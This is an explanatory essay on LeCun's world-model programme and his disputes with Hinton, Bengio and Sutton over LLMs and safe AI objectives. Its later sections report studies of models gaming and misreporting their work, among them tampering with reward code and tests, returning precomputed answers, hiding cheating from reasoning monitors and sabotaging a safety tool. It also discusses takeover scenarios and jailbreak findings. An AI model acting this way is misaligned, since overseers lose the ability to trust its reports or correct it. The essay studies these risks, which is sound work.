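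The ratio of what the child has seen to what the LLM has read therefore fell from 58 to 1.3 in eighteen months. The lower b reduced it by a factor of ten, and the larger amount of text by a factor of 4.5. If b is below about 0.8, the child has seen less than the LLM has read. LeCun still wrote in April 2026 that the child has seen more, but by July he was calling the two amounts about the same, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

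The lower value of b is probably the better one. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked LeCun's 2024 figure against another estimate, 8.75 megabits a second for each eye. That comes to about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes, as in his later slides. But the optic nerve may not be the right place to measure. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the data that human senses gather at 1 gigabit a second or more, and the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. Neither rate measures how much data a learner can use. Over a four-year-old's waking life, the first gives 80 times as much data as the LLM's text, and the second gives 72 megabytes, less than a millionth as much as the text.

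Fridman put a version of this objection to LeCun in their 2024 interview, saying that language is already compressed and that each byte of it may hold far more information than a byte of video. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun replied that language only approximately describes what people perceive and think, and that much thinking happens without it. For example, nobody needs words to imagine a water bottle turned by 90 degrees. He did allow that a simulated world might work in place of the real one.

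People born blind are a harder case for LeCun. They receive almost none of the data in his calculation and are as intelligent as anyone else, though they do have touch, hearing and the ability to move things. Video is also plentiful, and LeCun's own slides equate the child's 16,000 hours with 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube. His former colleagues at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, and it cannot clear a dinner table. The calculations show that there is a great deal of information outside text, but not that its volume is what LLMs lack.

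### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative changes what the model has to predict. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun told Fridman that if a camera pans across a room, a model might predict a wall and a light, but it cannot predict the picture on the wall or the texture of the carpet. A model that has to predict every pixel tends to average the possibilities, which produces a blur. For example, if a pen balanced on its tip could fall left or right, the model would predict a faint pen on each side.

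A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, never predicts the pixels. Training goes as follows.

1. Take two related observations, x and y. For example, x could be a video clip with parts hidden and y the complete clip, or x could be the present and y the next moment.
2. Networks called encoders turn each observation into a list of numbers, its representation: s_x = Enc(x) and s_y = Enc(y).
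3. Another network, the predictor, estimates the second representation from the first: p = Pred(s_x, a). Here a stands for whatever changed between the two, such as a movement of a robot's arm.
4. Adjust the networks to reduce the distance between p and s_y.

The encoder can leave out the carpet's texture, since including unpredictable details would only increase the error. *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation between LeCun and James Manyika of Google, compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the positions of individual molecules.

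The method can fail if the encoder produces the same numbers for every input, because prediction is then perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to train an encoder to match the output of a second encoder that changes more slowly. LeCun concedes in his 2024 slides that "we don't completely understand why it works". Newer versions of the method add a term to the objective that rewards more informative representations.

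A robot can plan with a JEPA that takes actions as an input. The planner predicts the representation that each of several action sequences would lead to, then picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal. To plan several steps ahead, it feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. LeCun's 2026 slides describe this as applying the model "auto-regressively", so errors could compound in his planner as well. He hopes to limit them with a hierarchy of models, in which the higher levels would predict further ahead in less detail. On a trip from New York to Paris, the top level would plan to reach the airport, and a lower one would work out how to get down to the street and hail a taxi.

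### What the approach has achieved

The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which researchers at Meta published in 2025 while LeCun still worked there. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), they trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. It correctly named the action in 77.3 percent of clips from Something-Something v2, a set of short videos of people handling objects. On recordings of people cooking, the correct next action was among its five best guesses about 40 percent of the time. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan movements for real robot arms without training on the particular task. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 percent for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them somewhere else.

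Later work supports the central idea. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), another survey, cites a study of what video models store internally. The study found that their representations are useful for choosing actions because the models are trained to predict rather than to reconstruct. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trained a robot controller on top of a fixed V-JEPA encoder, without the complete video generator that many rival systems build on. LeCun also said in a July talk, reported by The Next Web, that the video models can detect impossible events. Researchers test for this by checking whether a model's prediction error jumps when, say, an object vanishes. This ability falls far short of what a robot needs to load a dishwasher, but it is the sort of common sense that LeCun says LLMs lack.

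AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop this approach further, and in late May 2026 researchers around LeCun posted new papers. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) judged that the papers supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but showed that current models remain brittle. The company has said little about products. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, told a conference in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) adds that even the partners and suppliers of such start-ups sometimes don't know what the start-ups are working on. AMI may have better results than it has published. The published results show JEPA working on short laboratory tasks, and much of that work comes from LeCun's years at Meta.

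In his April 2026 slides, LeCun says that world models should not be video generators and that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on data such as video. In September a competitor, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's start-up World Labs, announced a generative model trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model is autoregressive, produces up to a minute of high-resolution video that is consistent in three dimensions, and improves with more computing power. LeCun's claim that token-based models do not work on such data now looks too strong, but Atlas does not settle the matter, because a model can generate convincing video and still predict the results of an action badly.

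### Hinton, Bengio and Sutton on what is missing

Hinton thinks that LeCun underestimates what it takes to predict text well. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that a model has to understand a sentence to predict its next word. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle in which some rooms in a house are white, some blue and some yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones to fade. A model can solve this without having seen a wall, but it has to keep track of the colours and how they change over time.

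Experiments on small models give Hinton partial support. *Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its choice of moves changed to match. But *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, reports a different result for a model trained on the turns of New York taxi journeys. It gave nearly perfect directions, but its implied map contained streets that do not exist, and its accuracy fell to about two thirds when the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets. Training a model to predict can therefore produce either a real understanding of a situation or a set of patterns that works only until something changes,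 and which of these a large LLM has probably varies by subject.

Bengio's position in 2023 was closer to LeCun's than their public quarrel suggested. He told The Hub that the systems of the time lacked some ingredients, which he called "System 2", psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. He said researchers might find them in a few years or in decades, and asked whether humanity could take the chance. He had changed his mind about the danger because models had improved so much with more computing power and data, without a scientific advance.

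Fifteen months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and other developers soon released similar models. Bengio's shorter estimate was right for reasoning in text. LeCun defines "System 2" more strictly, and on his 2026 slides it means searching for actions with a world model that predicts their consequences. He puts LLM agents under System 1, which goes straight from a situation to an action with "no reasoning". That classification is hard to reconcile with agents that write a plan, run a program, read the error message and revise the plan, even if they do this entirely in words.

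Sutton objects to LLMs for a different reason. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said they have no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens there can show them they were wrong. An animal, by contrast, tries things, sees the results and adjusts throughout its life.

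This also applies to much of LeCun's programme, because V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video in which it took no actions. The two men also disagree about the remedy, since Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and LeCun advises researchers in his slides to abandon it except for correcting a plan that has gone wrong. LeCun does include experiment in his account of curiosity. In the conversation with Manyika, he describes eight-month-old babies who repeatedly throw toys from a highchair to see whether everything falls.

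Developers have partly met Sutton's objection by rewarding models for programs that run and proofs that pass a checker, so that the models learn from the consequences of what they write. But this happens mostly in training. After release, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, so an agent that makes a mistake can avoid repeating it the next day only if someone records it where the agent will read it.

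### The evidence of late 2026

Progress in mathematics has weakened the sceptics' case. LeCun's Harvard slides of March 2024 listed mathematics among the weaknesses of LLMs, but in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

On 26 October OpenAI released another such result, a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper settling the invariant subspace problem, a question about linear operators that had been open for decades. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, according to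 *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software, as 박 reported from Seoul in October. His conversation with Manyika suggests that he does so because computers can check the results in both fields. This explains how LLMs came to succeed there, but it is a different argument from the one about text. If a model trained mainly on text can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, the shortage of physical data did not hold it back in mathematics. The exception is also large, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, so LLMs might help to invent whatever they lack.

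Results on paid work are more mixed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That rise over thirteen months does not look like stalled progress, but the best agent still falls short on most projects.

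The research group Epoch AI (November 2026) was stricter. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* it gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A better understanding of the physical world would not obviously fix these failures of judgement. They seem to fit Sutton's complaint, that the models never experience the consequences of what they do, better than LeCun's.

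The best evidence for LeCun's view is *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with questions about text. We would expect this pattern if models have learned words far better than the world. However, the total number of errors was small. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slight variations. The researchers also built the exam from questions that some model had already failed, so the mix of errors partly reflects how they chose the questions.

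Robotics is still where AI most clearly falls short of people. In Paris in July LeCun pointed out that there are still no domestic robots and no "Level 5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within limits set by their operators. No machine can learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. What people find easy is often hard for computers, and the reverse, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. LeCun's argument has been a good forecast of progress in robotics but a poor one of progress in abstract thought.

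### The five-year bet

In 2023, LeCun bet that systems able to reason and plan would replace autoregressive LLMs, and that bet has about eighteen months left. Today's leading systems reason and plan much better than GPT-4 did, but they still generate text one token at a time.

He told Manyika that LLMs which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". On that generous definition, he could claim to be winning, because developers now train and run models differently and the pure LLM has already lost ground. But an autoregressive LLM still produces every candidate. He also called this kind of search "very primitive" and said that it should take place among abstract representations instead of words, so he can't fairly count these systems as the replacement he had in mind.

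A fair test of LeCun's prediction would look at how the most widely used general-purpose assistants and agents produce their answers in June 2028. He would be right if most of them no longer generated text token by token, whether they planned with a JEPA or drafted a whole passage at once and refined it. Adding tools to a token-by-token model would not count. An LLM that consulted a separate world model before acting would vindicate part of his research, but the LLM would still be in use.

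On present evidence, LeCun will probably lose the bet. AMI has announced no product that could replace an LLM, and LeCun's own timetable is slow. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Losing the bet would not prove that LLMs can reach human level, since a technology can stay in use for decades without doing everything its makers hoped.

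### Danger without physical skill

LLMs could be dangerous even if LeCun is right about robots. A system that cannot pick up a cup can still write software, move money and instruct people to do physical work. Tegmark told The Hub that superhuman AI would be the fastest way to discover any other technology, and that someone could set it to work on a biological weapon. The dangerous part for an AI to do is the research, and LLMs are getting better at that kind of task. Mitchell answered that society has many layers of protection, and that an attacker would have to get through all of them. Those protections matter more in this scenario than whether the AI understands everyday physics.

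Physical skill matters most to the scenario in which machines do without people altogether. An AI that killed everyone would soon need far better robots than exist today to run the power stations and make computer chips, so slow progress in robotics would delay this kind of takeover. Tegmark's scenario of gradual replacement requires much less physical skill. Managers and officials work mostly through documents and conversation, so an AI could take over their decisions while people went on doing the manual work.

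A poor grasp of consequences can itself be dangerous. LeCun told his audience at Brown that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". He concludes that the industry should build something else, but companies are deploying these agents now.

LeCun's argument from text is therefore a reason to expect that machines will take longer to manage without people, but not that they never will. He says there is "no question" that machines will eventually surpass humans. AMI Labs aims to build machines with the understanding of the physical world that LLMs lack. If it succeeds, that gap will no longer protect people, and safety will depend on the objectives that engineers build into the new machines.

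## Whether safe objectives can be built into a machine

LeCun's reassurance about AI has never applied to a human-level LLM. In his June 2023 interview with The Hub, he called autoregressive LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and based his reassurance on a different design, which nobody had built. Its safety will depend on whether engineers can write an objective that a very capable machine can pursue without doing harm.

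His October 2026 remark that developers can fine-tune LLMs against dangerous answers, which 박 reported, sounds more relaxed. But fine-tuning does not add a separate check that every answer has to pass, so users can still look for a jailbreak, a wording that gets around the training. The UK's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found jailbreaks in every system it tested. Fine-tuning and other safeguards clearly help, though. The time its experts needed to find a jailbreak for one kind of biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

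LeCun's remark was also about answers, but an agent can do harm through its actions. His own design starts from predicting what those actions will do. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that at the same event he said this prediction was necessary for safety.

### How LeCun's machine would choose an action

LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he called a position paper. The machine has six modules.

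- Perception turns data from sensors into an estimate of the present state of the world.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions.
- The actor proposes actions and improves on them.
- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which is higher for worse states.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

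Suppose the machine has to carry a tray across a room. Perception estimates the current state, s[0], and the actor proposes a series of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model then predicts one state after another:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost module scores the predicted states, and the plan's total cost is the sum:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor keeps adjusting the planned actions to reduce F until it finds no better plan. It then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. In LeCun's version, the machine learns the world model and part of the cost from experience.

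The cost of a state has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

The designers write IC, the intrinsic cost, and the machine cannot change it. Its terms might measure damage to the robot, a low battery or pain in people nearby. TC, the trainable cost or critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the machine doesn't have to simulate the distant future in detail. The weights u and v set how much each term counts.

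In later lectures LeCun called the safety terms "guardrail objectives". In 2022, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* had already said that the fixed cost could include the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints". A guardrail is one more term in IC. If G measures some harm and w is its weight, every predicted state in which the harm occurs adds w × G to the cost of the plan, so the actor looks for a plan that avoids the harm.

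This is an advantage over fine-tuning, since the machine tests each plan against the guardrails before it acts. But LeCun also describes a faster mode for familiar tasks, in which a learned policy picks an action directly from the state, without using the world model or the cost. The machine would train this policy to imitate plans it had worked out slowly, so the guardrails would influence what the policy learns but wouldn't check its actions. The configurator also sets the guardrails' weights, so it could turn one off by giving it a weight near zero. Engineers could solve both problems by checking fast actions too and keeping the guardrails' weights constant, but this would make the machine somewhat slower and less flexible.

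### Why LeCun expects engineers to get the objective right

In his April 2023 conversation with Ng, LeCun said it was very unlikely that people would be clever enough to build superintelligent machines but not clever enough to give them good objectives. He thought designers could make such machines submissive or have them obey rules that serve humanity's interests.

This argument treats building a capable machine and choosing a good objective as much the same skill, but the history of deep learning suggests they are different. Developers have built very capable models without understanding in detail how they work, because training improves whatever the developers can measure. They can easily measure whether a model predicted the next word correctly, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a plan is good for humanity.

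A better argument in LeCun's paper concerns method. LeCun lists four ways to specify a machine's behaviour: programming each behaviour, writing an objective and letting the machine find the behaviour, training it to copy an expert, and having it work out from an expert's behaviour what the expert is trying to achieve. He prefers writing an objective to programming each behaviour because it takes less work and the machine can adapt when conditions change. That is true of a robot crossing a room, but the same adaptability makes it harder for the designers to foresee what the machine will do.

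LeCun's comparison with jet engines is also about how engineers make a machine safe. He told The Hub that AI safety would be a "difficult, arduous engineering project", and in October 2026, according to 박, he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. Engineers learned how jet engines fail by running them on test stands, firing dead birds into them and investigating crashes. Nobody could have listed all those failures in 1930. LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way, and told Ng that early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts.

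The main weakness of the comparison is that a planner, unlike a turbine blade, may find a way to pass its safety test while remaining dangerous. It searches for any action with a low cost, including actions rated low-cost only because the designers made a mistake. LeCun answers that engineers will find the mistakes while the machines are weak and confined, so his case depends on whether the mistakes show up that early.

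### An invented example

In Hinton's example, a machine told to reduce carbon dioxide gets rid of people. In a 2019 exchange on Facebook, LeCun said that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. So suppose the designers add a guardrail that gives a penalty of 1,000 to any plan in which the machine kills people directly. The plans and numbers in this illustration are invented.

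| Plan | Cost on the task | Total with first guardrail | Total with second guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get rid of people | 5 | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| A: replace coal and gas with wind and solar power | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B: fertilise the oceans so that algae absorb the gas | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| C: plant forests on most of the world's farmland | 30 | not yet found | 30 |

The first guardrail rules out getting rid of people. The machine chooses plan B because its penalty is 25, while plan A's is 40. But the algae use up the oxygen in the water as they rot, and fish die across whole oceans. No term in the objective measures that harm. The designers notice the problem in a trial and add a second guardrail, which adds 20 to the penalty for killing fish this way. Plan B's penalty is now 45, so the machine chooses A. Then a longer search finds plan C, which has a penalty of 30 and causes a famine. Neither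 guardrail applies, because the machine kills nobody directly and the fish are unharmed.

The designers also have to get the size of each penalty right. If the penalty for the dead fish were 10, B's total would be 35, which still beats A. They can't make every penalty infinite either. Building wind farms kills a few workers, so an infinite penalty for any risk of death would rule out plan A as well.

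A more capable machine considers more plans, which makes gaps in the objective more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in a thousand scores higher than every safe plan because it does some harm that the objective leaves out. A machine that compares 10 random plans has a 1 percent chance of finding such a plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. If the designers patch enough gaps to remove nine tenths of these harmful plans, the chance for the machine that compares 10,000 plans falls back to 63 percent. To keep the risk from rising, the designers have to reduce the share of harmful plans at least as fast as the number of plans compared grows.

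People could review the chosen plan before the machine carries it out, and anyone would reject one that caused a famine. Review would be difficult in LeCun's design because the world model predicts lists of numbers instead of words or pictures. Engineers would need a reliable way to translate these predictions into something people can understand, and a plan might be too long or too strange for a person to judge.

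### Knowing what people meant

Bengio's essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) describes the general problem that what people write down can differ from what they intend. He compared this to the gap between the letter of a law and its purpose, which companies exploit. A machine much better than a company's lawyers at finding loopholes would leave legislators little time to close them.

LeCun had drawn the opposite lesson from the same comparison. In a 2019 interview with Fridman, he said that people have designed objectives for one another for thousands of years, in the form of laws, and that he expected lawmaking and computer science to come together. Laws work well enough for societies to function, but this is partly because courts and police are stronger than most lawbreakers, and because most people would not murder anyone even if they found a loophole. A machine with only its written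 objective would have no such scruples, and courts and police would not be stronger than a superintelligent one.

In the carbon dioxide example, Hinton accepts that a superintelligent machine would know what its designers meant. But, as Ma reported, he does not think that understanding people's intentions would make their well-being the machine's main concern.

LeCun's own design shows how a machine could understand people's intentions without acting on them. The machine's knowledge of people is in the world model, and its goals are in the cost. Learning improves the world model but leaves the intrinsic cost as the designers wrote it. The machine may get better at predicting that people would be horrified by plan C, but unless some term in the cost penalizes their horror, the prediction won't affect which plan it chooses.

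The designers could add a penalty for human disapproval. That would rule out plan C if people knew about it in advance. But it would penalize only lightly a plan that kept them from finding out, or persuaded them that the famine had another cause. The penalty should depend on what people would think if they understood everything, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula.

### Tampering with the measurement

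Bengio's other objection is that a machine might tamper with its reward. A reward is a number that the machine tries to raise, equivalent to a cost with the sign reversed. If the machine can reach the computer that stores the number, it can get a higher reward by changing the number than by doing its task. In the carbon dioxide example, it could alter the gauges. Bengio warned that the machine would then have a reason to stop people from correcting them.

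*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Carson Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM would tamper with its own reward. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks with faulty rewards, starting with flattery and moving on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. In 32,768 trials it rewrote the code 45 times (about 0.14 percent), and in 7 of these it also changed the tests that would have revealed what it had done. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. The rate was low, and the researchers had designed the set-up to encourage the behaviour, but the model had generalised from lesser forms of cheating to tampering with its reward, which nobody had trained it to do.

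LeCun's design has some protection against this. He says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, not changed by learning or from outside, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The machine also applies its cost to the states it predicts. If it predicts correctly that altering a gauge will leave the carbon dioxide in the air, the predicted state still has a high cost, so the machine does not choose that plan. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, showed more generally that a machine has no incentive to rewrite its reward function if it judges future states by the function it has now.

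The protection fails if the machine's representation of the world amounts to its gauge readings. It could also fail through the critic, which learns from stored states and the costs that followed them. If a gauge breaks by accident and the recorded costs fall, the critic learns to predict low costs after a gauge breaks, which can lead the machine to favor later plans in which gauges break.

Making the intrinsic cost immutable also conflicts with LeCun's plan to correct mistakes as they appear. If nobody can change it, engineers cannot add the guardrail about fish. If they can change it, a machine clever enough to predict the change may have a reason to prevent it. Correcting mistakes over time, as with jet engines, requires machines that let people alter their objectives, and a fixed intrinsic cost does not provide that by itself.

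### Byrnes on the fixed and learned costs

Byrnes (2023) published the most detailed criticism of the design, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a month before the Munk Debate. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity for the intrinsic cost. It also suggests social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise, and finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes argued that the nonsocial drives would give a machine reasons to want control over its own circumstances. Engineers could leave some of them out, but a machine without curiosity might never learn enough to be useful.

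He then guessed at a way to build the social drives, since the paper gives no method. People might watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the humans nearby are happy, praising the robot or in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict the scores, freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

A machine could get nearly perfect scores from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. The network might also fail in odder ways, because it has to score scenes unlike any that people scored. In one of Byrnes's examples, the network wrongly gives very high scores to films with certain strange textures, so the machine makes such films and watches them over and over. The critic can make similar errors when it estimates the cost of plans unlike anything in its experience. In both cases the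 planner searches for the lowest cost, so it will tend to find the errors.

This argument concerns a design that LeCun had only sketched, and he could reply that he would build the drives differently. For instance, engineers could first train the network on a great deal of video, so that it learned far more about human feelings before anyone scored a frame. That should reduce the errors, but it would not settle whether the network had learned to reward people's welfare or only the visible signs of it, because the two nearly always occur together in ordinary video.

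Freezing the intrinsic cost network in LeCun's design also creates a problem, because its input comes from perception and the world model, which both keep learning. If perception changes how it represents a person in pain, the frozen cost may no longer recognise one. The engineers can stop perception from learning, or they can retrain the cost and give up immutability.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured how a learned objective fails under pressure. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they let one large network stand in for human judgement and trained smaller networks to imitate its scores. They then selected a language model's answers for high scores from a small network, and checked what the large one made of them. The true score first rose and then fell, following the curve

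R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small network. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10, while the small network's score keeps rising. Larger networks and more training data gave better results. So engineers can improve a learned objective and stop optimising before the peak, but they can't find the peak without the true score, which nobody has in the cases that worry Byrnes.

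Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless. He says kindness is clearly possible in principle, since something in most human brains produces it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections. Byrnes complains that the problem is given too little priority. He wrote that if someone proposed to create a new intelligent species and spent only a few sentences on whether it would care about people, the sensible response would be to stop all other work on the project until they had an answer.

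### Errors in the world model

Even a perfect objective would not help if the machine mispredicted the effects of its actions. A guardrail can only penalise harms that the world model predicts. LeCun accepts that predictions will be imperfect, because the world is partly random, the machine observes only part of it, and training data and computing power are limited. He proposes that the model predict several possible outcomes, so that a planner could avoid actions that might turn out very badly.

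In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent can exploit flaws in the model it is trained in. They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs. When the model had very little randomness, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. It survived an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 steps in the model, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random.

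Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was close to what LeCun suggests. They made the model's predictions more random so that the agent could not rely on any single error. The agent's average inside the model fell to 918 steps, but its average in the real game rose to 1,092, well above the 750 that counted as solving it. But too much randomness made the real results worse again, and they found the right amount by trying the agents in the real game, where failure only meant starting again.

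### Experiments on misspecified objectives

The clearest recent evidence comes from LLMs that write software. Their developers reward them for passing automatic tests, although users want a program that works.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that in METR's own evaluations, OpenAI's o3 exploited scoring errors or bypassed the task in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set. METR's main explanation was that o3 could see the scoring program in the first set. On one problem, o3 was supposed to speed up a calculation, but instead it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that. After one such attempt, METR asked o3 ten times whether it had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This is a small case of what Hinton describes, because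 o3 could tell what people wanted but still did something else.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to end the program early so that the tests never ran. A second model that read its written reasoning caught 95 percent of these cases, compared with 60 percent for one that saw only its actions. Baker's team then added a kind of guardrail, a penalty for reasoning about cheating. With a strong penalty, the model stopped writing down its intention but kept cheating. The penalty reduced the reward for stating the plan, so training favoured cheating without stating it, which the penalty did not cover, as in the carbon dioxide example.

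Instructions sometimes work much better. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered tests to contradict the written task description, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of one set of realistic problems. Strict instructions to stop and report the conflict cut its cheating rate from over 90 percent to about 1 percent on a set of shorter problems, but helped much less on the realistic ones.

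A faulty objective can also change a model's behaviour on other tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports that after the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage work on AI safety. When the researchers asked it for a tool to detect cheating, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12 percent of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider bad behaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated on nearly every task. LeCun could fairly call this fix engineering, but it limited the spread of the bad behaviour without correcting the original objective.

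A 2026 study, *The Hot Mess of AI* by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, supports him in another way. It measured how much of a model's error came from consistently aiming at the wrong thing and how much came from inconsistency between attempts. The longer models reasoned, the larger the share due to inconsistency. On hard tasks, larger models were not reliably more consistent. If this continues, failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal, and the aircraft industry's methods work best on accidents. But the trend could reverse, since developers are working hard to make agents more consistent.

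The programming tests failed as objectives because they measured the wrong thing. LeCun can object that all these models are LLMs, which he has long called unsafe, and that his machine would not learn its behaviour from rewards in this way, but changing the architecture does not change what an objective measures. A machine that plans directly against a written objective might exploit its flaws more thoroughly. Forlini reported LeCun's comment that the agents in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He was criticising how OpenAI had confined them, but his words also fairly describe agents following a misspecified objective.

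### Instincts, guardrails and doubt

By August 2025 Hinton and LeCun were recommending similar approaches. Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", because the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan, in which the two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones such as not running people over.

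Engineers could write the simpler rules, because a machine can measure where people are standing. The terms for empathy and submission would have to cover plan C, but nobody knows how to write them. Hinton and LeCun agree on what the machine needs, but LeCun is far more confident that someone will develop it in time.

Bengio would rather not rely on a single written objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Michael Cohen and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and estimates how likely statements are to be true. Developers could use it to check another system's actions. It would consider several theories of what might happen and what counts as harm, average their predictions, giving more weight to theories that fit the evidence better, and block an action if the probability of harm were too high. Suppose a theory with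 a weight of 90 percent predicts no harm from a plan, while another with a weight of 10 percent predicts a 50 percent chance of famine. The average probability of harm is 5 percent, so a limit of 1 percent would block the plan.

Unlike a written guardrail, this check can work against a harm the designers forgot, if even an unlikely theory includes it. It still fails if no theory does, and setting a very low limit would also block useful actions. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is working on the idea. He too is relying on an unproven design, but he wants strict limits on capable agents until it is shown to work.

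## Whether a capable machine would seek control without being told to

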